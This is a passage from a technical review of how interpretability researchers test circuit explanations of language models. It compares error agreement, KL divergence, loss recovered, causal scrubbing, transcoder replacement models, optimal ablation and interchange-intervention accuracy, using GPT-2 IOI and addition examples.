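| IOI, hand-built | 94.9% / 14.8% | 71.3% / 40.0% | 98.4% / 10.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 91.1% / 11.3% | 80.9% / 24.1% | 96.3% / 8.3% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 81.9% / 42.4% | 73.4% / 51.8% | 92.3% / 45.8% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 93.0% / 11.1% | 84.3% / 17.3% | 92.7% / 15.4% |
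| Docstring, hand-built | 72.9% / 35.8% | 43.4% / 38.9% | 77.3% / 42.4% |
| Docstring, ACDC (threshold 0.005) | 61.6% / 53.3% | 65.4% / 56.3% | 79.6% / 41.5% |
| Docstring, ACDC (threshold 0.02) | 71.1% / 37.2% | 54.3% / 41.9% | 73.9% / 39.0% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 56.7% / 69.4% | 57.3% / 66.3% | 85.9% / 60.0% |

On IOI, a gap remains in all twelve cases, ranging from about 22 to 88 percentage points. Close calls can't explain it. Results on the docstring task are mixed. The hand-built circuit's gap nearly vanishes under resample ablation, mostly because the circuit reproduces far fewer right answers there than under mean ablation. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces errors better than successes under both mean and resample ablation, but under optimal ablation it reproduces successes better, by 26 points. Miller and colleagues found that average scores depend heavily on the ablation, and error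 agreement does too.

Matching also reduced several of the gaps on ARC questions. On a subtraction task with Llama-3.1 8B, only 20 of the model's 56 errors had a match, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

Output bias is the hardest of the three explanations to dismiss. On IOI, choosing replacement activations conditioned on the model's errors could raise error agreement, but adding a constant to the repeated name's score raised it at least as much, with about the same loss of correct agreement. For Qwen, fitting a separate constant for each candidate answer raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Much of what the Qwen circuit lacked was therefore a fixed preference among the answer labels, although adding that preference at the output doesn't show how the model produces it.

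### Restoring the omitted heads

If GPT-2's IOI errors come from parts of the model outside the hand-built circuit, adding those parts to the circuit should make it reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues used another 60,000 prompts to look for these parts. They searched with 42,584 of the prompts, including 463 that GPT-2 got wrong, and used the rest to choose among the results.

1. Each candidate addition was the output of one attention head at one kind of position, such as the last word or the first mention of the repeated name. There were 3,574 candidates.
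2. Gradients provided a quick estimate of how much each addition would help. The researchers then tested the most promising ones exactly, alone and in combination.
3. They scored each extended circuit on its error agreement, with a small penalty for size and a heavy one for losing more than half a percentage point of correct agreement.
4. From the circuits within that half-point limit, they looked for the smallest that kept at least 90% of the best improvement in error agreement, and pruned it further. It had 63 additions.

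They then fixed this circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| Hand-built, with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.44% |
| Hand-built, with 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.11% |

The bias reduces correct agreement by exactly as much as the additions do but recovers about a tenth as many errors. Unlike a general tendency to choose the repeated name, the 63 additions therefore carry information about which prompts GPT-2 gets wrong on this task.

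Zhang and colleagues also made random additions with the same structure. Their error agreement ranged from 17.3% to 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. None came close to 75%, but the median is twice the original circuit's figure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from restoring almost any of the omitted heads.

The additions recovered 137 errors and lost 106 right answers, so overall agreement rose from 98.60% to 98.72%, a difference most researchers would ignore. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell further, by 0.85 points, which exceeded the half-point limit set for the search.

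### How the circuit comes to choose the wrong name

In a prompt such as "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the original circuit's subject inhibition heads steer the name movers away from Courtney, so they copy Sara. Zhang and colleagues used the 137 recovered errors to find out how the added heads change this process.

The larger effect involves the object, here the bone. Some of the added heads carry information from the object's position to the subject inhibition heads, which changes the signal those heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When the researchers inserted only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

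They also tested the object's role directly by replacing the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would have taken from the word "snack", while leaving the prompt unchanged. The extended circuit then chose the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this but held the subject inhibition heads at their previous values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the inhibition heads, but the experiment doesn't identify which difference between a bone and a snack matters.

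A smaller effect begins at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, and therefore the keys that the name movers use to find it. Restoring these keys made the original circuit reproduce 35 of the 137 errors, while restoring the keys at the other positions reproduced none. With the altered keys, the name movers retrieve less of the correct name, and "negative" name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, retrieve more of it.

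The additions also help under resample ablation, although the search used mean ablation. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. The improvement is therefore less likely to be an artefact of one ablation method.

Other evidence suggests that the object affects GPT-2's answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), a small study of 300 IOI prompts, found that the model failed on 93.3% of the prompts about "the keys" and 7.5% of those about seven other objects. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five sets of prompts. The study also identified an internal feature that responds to the word and correlates strongly with failure, but removing it didn't restore the correct answers.

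Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the correct name as a failure, so some of these failures may not involve the repeated name at all. Their scoring rule also explains why GPT-2's accuracy was 79.7% on their prompts, while Zhang and colleagues, who compared just the two names, measured 99.1%. Any measure of error agreement depends on which answers researchers allow, because that determines which outputs count as model errors.

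The ablation can also give a circuit the answer. The hand-built IOI circuit keeps certain heads only at certain words, such as the second mention of the repeated name, and the researchers decide which word that is. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts that repeat both names. In one of them, John and Mary go to a store, the next sentence says that Mary was happy, and the last one begins "John gave a drink to". A rule that discards repeated names would discard both names here. GPT-2 itself preferred the right name only about 89% of the time, while the circuit was almost always right. The circuit's preference for the correct name was 1.285 times as strong as the model's, and 2.586 times as strong when the correct name appeared three times.

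This happens because mean ablation cuts off every name except the second "John" from the heads that detect repetition, so John is the only name the circuit can suppress. In the full model, one of the subject inhibition heads divides its attention between John and the second "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", and it shows how a circuit can outperform its model because of the way researchers test it. They did not find it on ordinary IOI prompts, which repeat only one name, so it doesn't explain the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied.

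### Worst-case tests

To measure error agreement, researchers select prompts in advance and check them for mismatches between the circuit and the model. They can instead search all the prompts for the largest mismatch, whether or not the model is right. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations for resample ablation, and calculated the KL divergence between model and circuit for all one million pairs.

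Besides IOI and the docstring task, they tested a circuit for "greater-than", a task in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In their main test, the replacement could come from any prompt of the same general form. In a milder version, as in the original studies, it came from a prompt that shared details such as the place and object.

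| Circuit | Any replacement: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Matched replacement: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The means in the main test are high partly because the replacements change the object and place as well as the names. The researchers consider this fair because the published account of the IOI circuit gives no role to either. But even with matched replacements, the worst IOI case is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

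The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. For example, GPT-2 completes "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", but the circuit completes it with "them". With matched replacements, the circuit chose the repeated name in all ten of the worst cases, while GPT-2 was right. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that components outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. The heads that Zhang and colleagues restored two years later partly fit this suggestion, because they carry information about the object, but they do so for other objects as well as romantic ones.

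In these failures the model is right and the circuit is wrong, which is the reverse of what error agreement detects. A search for the highest KL divergence tends to find such cases because the divergence is very large only when the model gives high probability to an answer that the circuit gives very low probability. When models make errors, they often don't give any answer high probability. A circuit could therefore pass this worst-case test and still give the right answer on most of the inputs its model gets wrong.

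The greater-than circuit did best, and the paper judges it partly by the task. In the matched test, all of the circuit's most likely answers in the ten worst cases were valid, meaning later than the starting year. In several of those cases, GPT-2's top answer after 1520 was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are valid, but the circuit did not reproduce the model's answer.

A sample can miss the true worst case, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many independent samples a given level of assurance requires. With 1,049 samples, for example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. For the 99.9th percentile and a 99.9% chance, the required number rises to 31,236.

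In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove how closely a circuit matches the model instead of testing it on sampled inputs. They use neural network verification software to find circuits whose outputs stay within a distance δ of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. The guarantee also covers the model's errors in that region, because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. However, the circuit can still give a different answer where the model's top two scores differ by less than 2δ, since one score can fall by δ while the other rises by δ. Guaranteeing that the circuit reproduces an error with a small gap between these scores therefore requires a very small δ. So far, they have applied the method only to image models.

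### What error agreement leaves open

High error agreement means little unless correct agreement is also high. A circuit that always chose the repeated name would reproduce all of GPT-2's IOI errors and none of its right answers. High scores on both measures don't guarantee an explanation either. The rule "pick the name that occurs once, except on these 884 prompts" would score 100% on both in the 100,000-prompt test, but it doesn't describe how GPT-2 works and would miss every error on new prompts.

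Testing on new prompts rules out a memorised list of the model's errors, but a circuit could still predict the errors using different steps from the model's. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test. The test is necessary for claiming that a circuit explains the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. Someone who claims only that a circuit can do the task doesn't need the test, but then has no grounds for using the circuit to predict when the model will fail.

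For tasks with more than two answers, they also recommend reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the inputs the model gets wrong. If a circuit reproduces 60% of the model's errors exactly and is wrong on 85% of those inputs, it gives a different wrong answer on 25% and the correct answer on 15%. The 25% would be some evidence that the circuit has captured something about which inputs are difficult, even though it can't predict the model's answers to them.

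The standard score, KL divergence, doesn't reliably identify which circuits agree better with the model. Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks and compared circuits of the same size. Under resample ablation, KL divergence gave the better score to the circuit with lower agreement on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors were small. The average difference in agreement was 0.9 to 2 points, or about one or two prompts in a test set of 100, so chance probably explains some of the errors. For one task, greater-than, they gave circuits credit for any valid year rather than for the model's own answer, so that part of the comparison measures task faithfulness.

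Their follow-up experiment is more convincing. They selected 100 pairs that KL divergence had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, with an average difference of 3.4 points. They then gave both circuits back some of the original signals that ablation had replaced. For 96 pairs, restoring some set of signals reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough. The ablation had therefore contributed to the wrong ranking by changing the circuits' inputs. Geng and colleagues don't propose this as a new score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

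## Prediction loss or output match as the target

Circuit tests mostly use narrow tasks with a short list of possible answers, but a language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word or word-piece) of any text. Success is usually measured by prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. An explanation can aim to preserve the model's loss or its outputs. Preserving the loss is a form of task faithfulness, because loss depends on the true token, which serves as h(x), while preserving the outputs is model faithfulness.

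### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had to choose between prediction loss and output match when they designed a general test for explanations of neural networks. *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test works.

1. The researchers write their hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the network. For example, part A might check whether the first of three input numbers is greater than 3.
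2. If A does only that, its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number above 3. The algorithm swaps in an activation from an input chosen at random among those that are equivalent under the hypothesis.
3. Parts that don't matter under the hypothesis get their activations from random inputs.
4. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements in the same run. The researchers repeat this many times and average the loss.

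If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same. The team's score is

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%,

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model has the same average loss as the original. Scores can also exceed 100% or fall below zero.

Chan and colleagues used the test on induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B the next time it sees A. A simple version of the usual explanation recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. They then allowed information to flow through additional pathways, which raised the score to 86%.

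### Equal loss with different outputs

Suppose a model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1. A replacement also gives the true token 0.5, but gives the other two 0.1 and 0.4. The loss is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for both, because it depends only on the true token's probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.416 nats.

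The two measures have almost the same formula. If p(k) is the model's probability for token k, q(k) is the replacement's and t(k) is the true probability, then

- increase in loss = sum over k of t(k) × log(p(k)/q(k))
- KL divergence = sum over k of p(k) × log(p(k)/q(k))

The only difference is that the first formula weights the tokens by their true probabilities, and the second by the model's probabilities. The results are therefore equal if the model's probabilities are the true ones. If they aren't, the first can be negative, whereas the second, the KL divergence, never is. A negative value means that the replacement predicts better than the model.

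Averaging over inputs hides further differences. In one example from critics of causal scrubbing, a program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its answers are always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, the test replaces it with 1 or −1 at random. Half of the time, the answer stays the same. In a quarter of cases it falls by 2 and becomes correct, and in another quarter it rises by 2 and is 4 too high. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the replacement changes half of the answers.

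Comparing the losses on each input would reveal this cancellation, but not the difference in the first example, where the losses are equal on the same input.

### The argument that errors are noise

The Redwood team knew they could compare outputs directly, but they preferred loss because some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and matching every output would require explaining what causes the noise. Their example is an untrained, randomly initialised network, whose outputs vary from input to input even though it isn't doing anything interesting.

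Defenders of loss also point out that a researcher may want to explain average performance. Someone who knows why a model does well on test data might be able to predict whether it will do well on new data. Random interference inside the model is irrelevant to that prediction, but an explanation that leaves it out will have a worse KL divergence.

Critics answer that a hypothesis can preserve the loss and still change the function. One imagined a network that has learned sin(x) and is tested on data where the correct answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, cos(x) has the same average squared error as sin(x), so the hypothesis that the network computes cos(x) would get a perfect score. The team replied that the researcher should choose a metric that suits the question, such as the distance from sin(x). The critic responded that researchers don't know in advance which function a large network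 computes, but they can compare its outputs before and after scrubbing.

The team also replied, correctly, that close outputs don't guarantee a complete explanation. If two components each add sin(x) and a third subtracts it, an explanation with only one of the first two matches the output perfectly but misses the other two components. The loss wouldn't reveal the missing components either, so this is a reason to test the intermediate steps as well as the outputs.

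The noise argument is strongest when the goal is to explain performance. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson give the example of a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that leaves its average loss unchanged. Describing only the first computation fully explains the model's performance but doesn't predict its outputs.

However, KL divergence penalises an explanation very little for missing small amounts of noise. Suppose the true probability of one of two answers is 0.8, and a model gives it 0.75 on a random half of the inputs and 0.85 on the other half. An explanation that always gives 0.8 has an average KL divergence from the model of only 0.008 nats. The randomly initialised network is also less of a problem than it seems. An untrained language model usually gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so the explanation "it guesses almost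 uniformly" would match it fairly closely. Noise matters more for exact agreement on the top token, because tiny differences in probability decide which token comes top.

The argument also assumes that researchers can tell which errors are noise. GPT-2's mistakes on indirect object identification might have looked like noise until Zhang and colleagues reproduced most of them by restoring attention heads that the published circuit leaves out. *Failure by Interference* reports a similar result for language models' mistakes in closing brackets. In models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, some components reliably favoured the right bracket and others favoured wrong ones. Errors occurred when the unreliable components had more influence on the prediction. Increasing the contribution of the reliable ones substantially improved performance.

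Those errors had causes that researchers could find and change. Some of GPT-2's other errors may well be noise, but that claim needs evidence. A score based on average loss doesn't require that evidence, because an explanation can omit the cause of an error without scoring worse if the average stays the same.

### A high score with a worse loss than a constant guess

The Redwood team's other test case was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Part of their hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. This part recovered 93% of the loss. The full hypothesis, which also specified how those heads get their information, recovered 72%.

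26% of the test strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed model under the full hypothesis. The table below includes this constant guess's loss recovered and accuracy, calculated from the team's other figures.

| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
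| Hypothesis about the three heads | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Full hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The baseline causes this. The original model is extremely confident, so shuffling its outputs makes them confidently wrong on 39% of the strings, and the loss is very large. Almost any hypothesis looks good by comparison. If the constant guess counted as 0% instead of the shuffled outputs, the hypothesis about the three heads would score 48% and the full hypothesis −113%.

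The team acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model is overconfident and would probably beat the constant guess if its probabilities were recalibrated. Its 82% accuracy supports their view, since always answering "unbalanced" gives 74%.

Switching to KL divergence wouldn't have helped. The original model is almost always right and almost certain, so its probabilities nearly match the true labels and the two measures give nearly the same result. A percentage needs a sensible baseline with either measure.

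A co-author later wrote of causal scrubbing scores in general, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers face the same choice when they simplify a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of "features", which it selects from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that people can understand each feature. A transcoder uses such features to predict the output of an MLP block from its input. (MLP blocks are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, between the attention layers.)

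To test an autoencoder, researchers splice its reconstruction of an activation into the running model and measure the loss recovered. The baseline is usually the loss with the activation set to zero, which can be very high. If the model's original loss is 3 nats, the baseline is 10, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.35, then the loss recovered is 95%. Yet the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the true tokens has fallen to about 70% of its original value.

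Critics of the loss recovered metric argued that a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens. Others doubted that changes among unlikely tokens were worth explaining, but conceded that researchers might want to know when a reconstruction changes a model's confident wrong answer to a different wrong answer. For example, a model might give the true token a probability of 0.3 and two wrong tokens 0.6 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the top answer changes and the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.896 nats, but the loss stays at 1.204 nats.

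KL divergence is a reasonable compromise in this debate, because it gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Researchers can also train an autoencoder on the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output with the reconstruction in place. The training target is then output match, which requires no true labels. But this doesn't force the reconstruction to resemble the original activation, since later layers might turn a different activation into the same output. Circuits chosen by KL divergence also missed most of GPT-2's errors.

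The more common training target is the activation itself. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, to minimise the squared error between the real and predicted MLP outputs. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Their best version left 27.07% of the variance unexplained on average, with 360 active features per token. The middle layers were the hardest to predict. In a version with the same number of active features in every layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, and the best version reduced this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

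This target is faithful to the model in that it uses no labels, but a small error in the activations can have a large effect on the output if later layers are sensitive to it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders against a simpler replacement that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and applies a learned correction. The transcoders ranked between two versions of the neuron method on unexplained variance, but their KL divergence from the original model was substantially higher than that of any version of the neuron method.

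Some papers still use loss or task performance. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) evaluates its transcoders by the change in loss, and replacing a single weight matrix in GPT-2 with one changed the loss by about 0.0005. Such a small change is encouraging, but by the formula above it could also result from larger changes that cancel out. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) measured performance on image tasks without further training. Performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but dropped when they replaced every layer at every position. As with any accuracy score, two models can perform similarly while giving different answers.

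### Replacement models and stored errors

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that uses cross-layer transcoders to build replacement models, which researchers study in place of the original. Their "attribution graphs" trace how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two kinds of replacement model.

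- A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions for all MLP outputs.
- A local replacement model adds the difference between the real output and the prediction back in at each layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a full replacement model gave the same top token as the original on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. A local replacement model, which also has its attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their original values, can match the original exactly.

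If y is an MLP's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, the stored error is e = y − ŷ. The local model uses ŷ + e, which always equals y, so the match is exact. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, because e would then equal y. The match therefore doesn't show how good the features are.

The local model also reproduces every mistake that the original makes on the given prompts, so its error agreement is 100% by construction. If the features missed the cause of a mistake, that cause is in the stored error, in a form that can't be read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local model behaves identically to the original "only on the given input", because the stored errors are specific to that input.

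Researchers therefore need to know how much the features contribute. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement and completeness scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than through stored errors. Zhuo and colleagues found that their better reconstruction raised both scores. Neither score measures agreement with the model's answers, so it makes sense to report them alongside the full replacement model's top-token match.

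Some reported matches are much higher than 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacement models for four sizes of language model on 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, and counted how often the replacement and the original had the same top token. They matched 98.7% of the time for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters). The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit for extracting information at that size. The high match makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a replacement can produce the same token through different steps.

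The 98.7% and the 50% come from different models, transcoders and prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. A match on the prompts under study is more useful for interpreting those prompts, while general text is a better test of how far the replacement can stand in for the model elsewhere. Researchers should say whether they included stored errors, because including all of them guarantees a 100% match.

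### Optimal ablation

The choice between loss and output match also affects how researchers remove a component. Replacing its activation can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, such as an activation from a different input. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers relies entirely on one component. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead carries its value from an input with the other answer, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

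Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x)),

where M_A(x, a) is the model's output on x with component A held at a, and L is the KL divergence from the original output. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because the average over randomly chosen constants can't be lower than the result for the best one. In tests on indirect object identification, the damage from optimal ablation for the median component was 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of that from resample ablation.

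The formula contains M(x) but no true label. Li and Janson considered measuring loss on the labels instead and gave several reasons against it. One practical reason is that comparing with the model's output takes fewer examples, because a text shows only which token came next, while the model gives a probability for every possible next token. This comparison would also be a good way to estimate loss on the true labels if the model's probabilities were nearly correct, but Li and Janson warn that they may not be. Larger models have a loss more than 1 nat lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's probabilities must be at least that far from the true ones on average.

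An important reason to use the model's own output as the target is that a circuit can outperform the full model on true labels. The model may do worse on one task because some of its components serve other tasks. A search for the lowest loss on true labels would discard those components, even though they affect what the model does. When the target is the model's own output, no circuit can score better than the full model, so discarding them can't improve on its score. However, an average score can still hide rare errors.

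Li and Janson do use correct answers elsewhere in the paper. To find where GPT-2-XL stores facts, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability each component restored. They used only prompts that the model completes correctly, and gave a component no extra credit for raising the probability above the model's own.

They also used optimal ablation to read a prediction from the middle of the network, by replacing the outputs of all later attention layers at the last position with constants. They chose the constants so that the prediction would match the model's final output, and by about layer 35 of GPT-2-XL the remaining loss was below 0.01. They counted it as a benefit that earlier predictions could be more accurate than the final one. On a topic classification task with misleading examples in the prompt, predictions from the best layer were 28.8 percentage points more accurate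 than the model's own answers. Such a prediction might show that the model had computed the right topic before later layers overrode it, but it is the wrong one to use for finding out what the model will answer.

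## Matching the computation as well as the answers

An explanation can match a network's output on every tested input, including those the network gets wrong, and still describe the wrong steps. For example, a network might receive four bits, a₁ to a₄, and output 1 when an even number of them are 1. It could check whether a₁ = a₂, check whether a₃ = a₄, and output 1 if the two checks give the same result. Or it could compare a₁ with a₃ and a₂ with a₄, then combine the results in the same way. Both algorithms give the right output on all 16 possible inputs, so testing outputs can't show which one the network runs.

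Changing an intermediate result can show which values a network's first comparison uses. On the input 0000, every comparison is true and the output is 1. On 0100, a₁ and a₂ differ but a₁ and a₃ don't. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0000 but replaces the result of its first comparison with the result from 0100. If that comparison is between a₁ and a₂, it becomes false and the output changes to 0. If it is between a₁ and a₃, it stays true and the output stays 1.

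Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing makes similar swaps, but only where the hypothesis implies that they shouldn't change the network's behavior. An interchange intervention can also test a prediction about what the network's new answer will be.

### Causal abstraction and the carry

The theory behind these experiments is causal abstraction. An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network M if changing A's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of M. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that whether this is true always depends on an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that corresponds to each variable.

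Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score. They take a base input b and a counterfactual input c, and run both the algorithm and the network on b. In the algorithm, they set a variable V to the value it has on c. In the network, they do the same with Z, the part aligned with V. The score is the share of pairs on which the two outputs match:

interchange intervention accuracy = P(M(b, with Z from c) = A(b, with V from c)).

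Mueller and colleagues' benchmark MIB illustrates this with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that language models add the way children learn to, by carrying a one when the units add up to ten or more. For 17 + 25, the units make 12, so the carry is 1, the tens make 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the units make 7, so the carry is 0. If the algorithm works on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, the tens make 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer is 32.

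The researchers then run the language model on 17 + 25 and replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with the values they take on 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, the pair counts as a match. If it still answers 42, the features probably don't control the carry. An answer of 77 would suggest that the features hold the whole answer to 30 + 47.

### Where the intended function enters

The intended function h affects this test in several ways, even though the target, 32, is the wrong answer to 17 + 25 and the model wouldn't normally give it.

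The algorithm A chosen as the hypothesis is usually a textbook one. With no intervention, it gives the correct answer on every input, A(x) = h(x), so it cannot reproduce any of the model's errors.

Researchers also have to search for the alignment between variables and the model's activations. A variable rarely corresponds to individual neurons, so they often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in activation space.

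1. The researchers choose a layer and a position in the text, and decide how many directions the variable may occupy.
2. DAS rotates the activation vector into new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable.
3. It swaps those coordinates between pairs of inputs, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation.
4. It adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

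DAS can find structure that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning both are "same" or both are "different". Researchers couldn't match sets of its neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they could after a rotation. However, the training target in step 4 is the output of algorithm A, so DAS searches for whatever makes the network behave like A.

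Mueller and colleagues discard every example on which the model gets the base input or the counterfactual wrong. Gemma-2 2B answers 65% of their addition questions correctly. If it did equally well on the counterfactuals and its errors were independent, about 42% of the pairs would remain. M and h are identical on the remaining inputs, so an algorithm that also predicted the model's mistakes would not score higher for doing so. Mueller and colleagues suggest that future versions could try to explain failures as well.

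The filter is reasonable, because it is hard to say what should happen to a carry in a sum the model can't do. But it removes the clearest evidence against the textbook algorithm. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network that departs from an algorithm on even one input does not strictly implement that algorithm, but rather a variant that includes the mistake.

They nevertheless see reasons to prefer the textbook version. It may be simpler and predict more, and a larger system may correct the network's mistakes, bringing the behaviour closer to the ideal. It is also the only version that lets researchers say an internal state misrepresents something, for example that the network gave the wrong answer because it treated two different objects as the same. Under the variant with the mistake built in, that state would not count as a misrepresentation. This is a good reason to use h to describe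 an error, but not to leave the error out of the test.

### What a high score establishes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, take a perfect score to mean that the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions the researchers performed. The explanation may not hold for other inputs, variables or interventions.

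Even a perfect score may reveal nothing about how a model reached its answer. In MIB's multiple-choice tasks, one variable stores the final answer. Swapping the model's entire activation vector for that variable scored 99% or 100% in the best layer for every model tested. Close to the output, the activation at the last position determines the answer, so swapping all of it makes the model give its answer to the counterfactual question, which the filter ensures is correct. A match there is therefore expected whatever steps led to the answer.

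The variable for the position of the correct option is a better test, because the swap should make the model choose whichever option the base question lists at that position. On simple questions about colours, DAS scored between 91% and 100% for this variable in the best layer, depending on the model.

Results for the carry were much worse. Gemma-2's were at chance, and the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B reached only 65%, although Llama answers 96% of addition questions correctly. Mueller and colleagues say these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

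### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a different mechanism in related models. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or about 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of a single operand, such as whether the first number was even.

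Many neurons together produce the answer. Each slightly raises the scores of many candidate answers, and the right one usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type.

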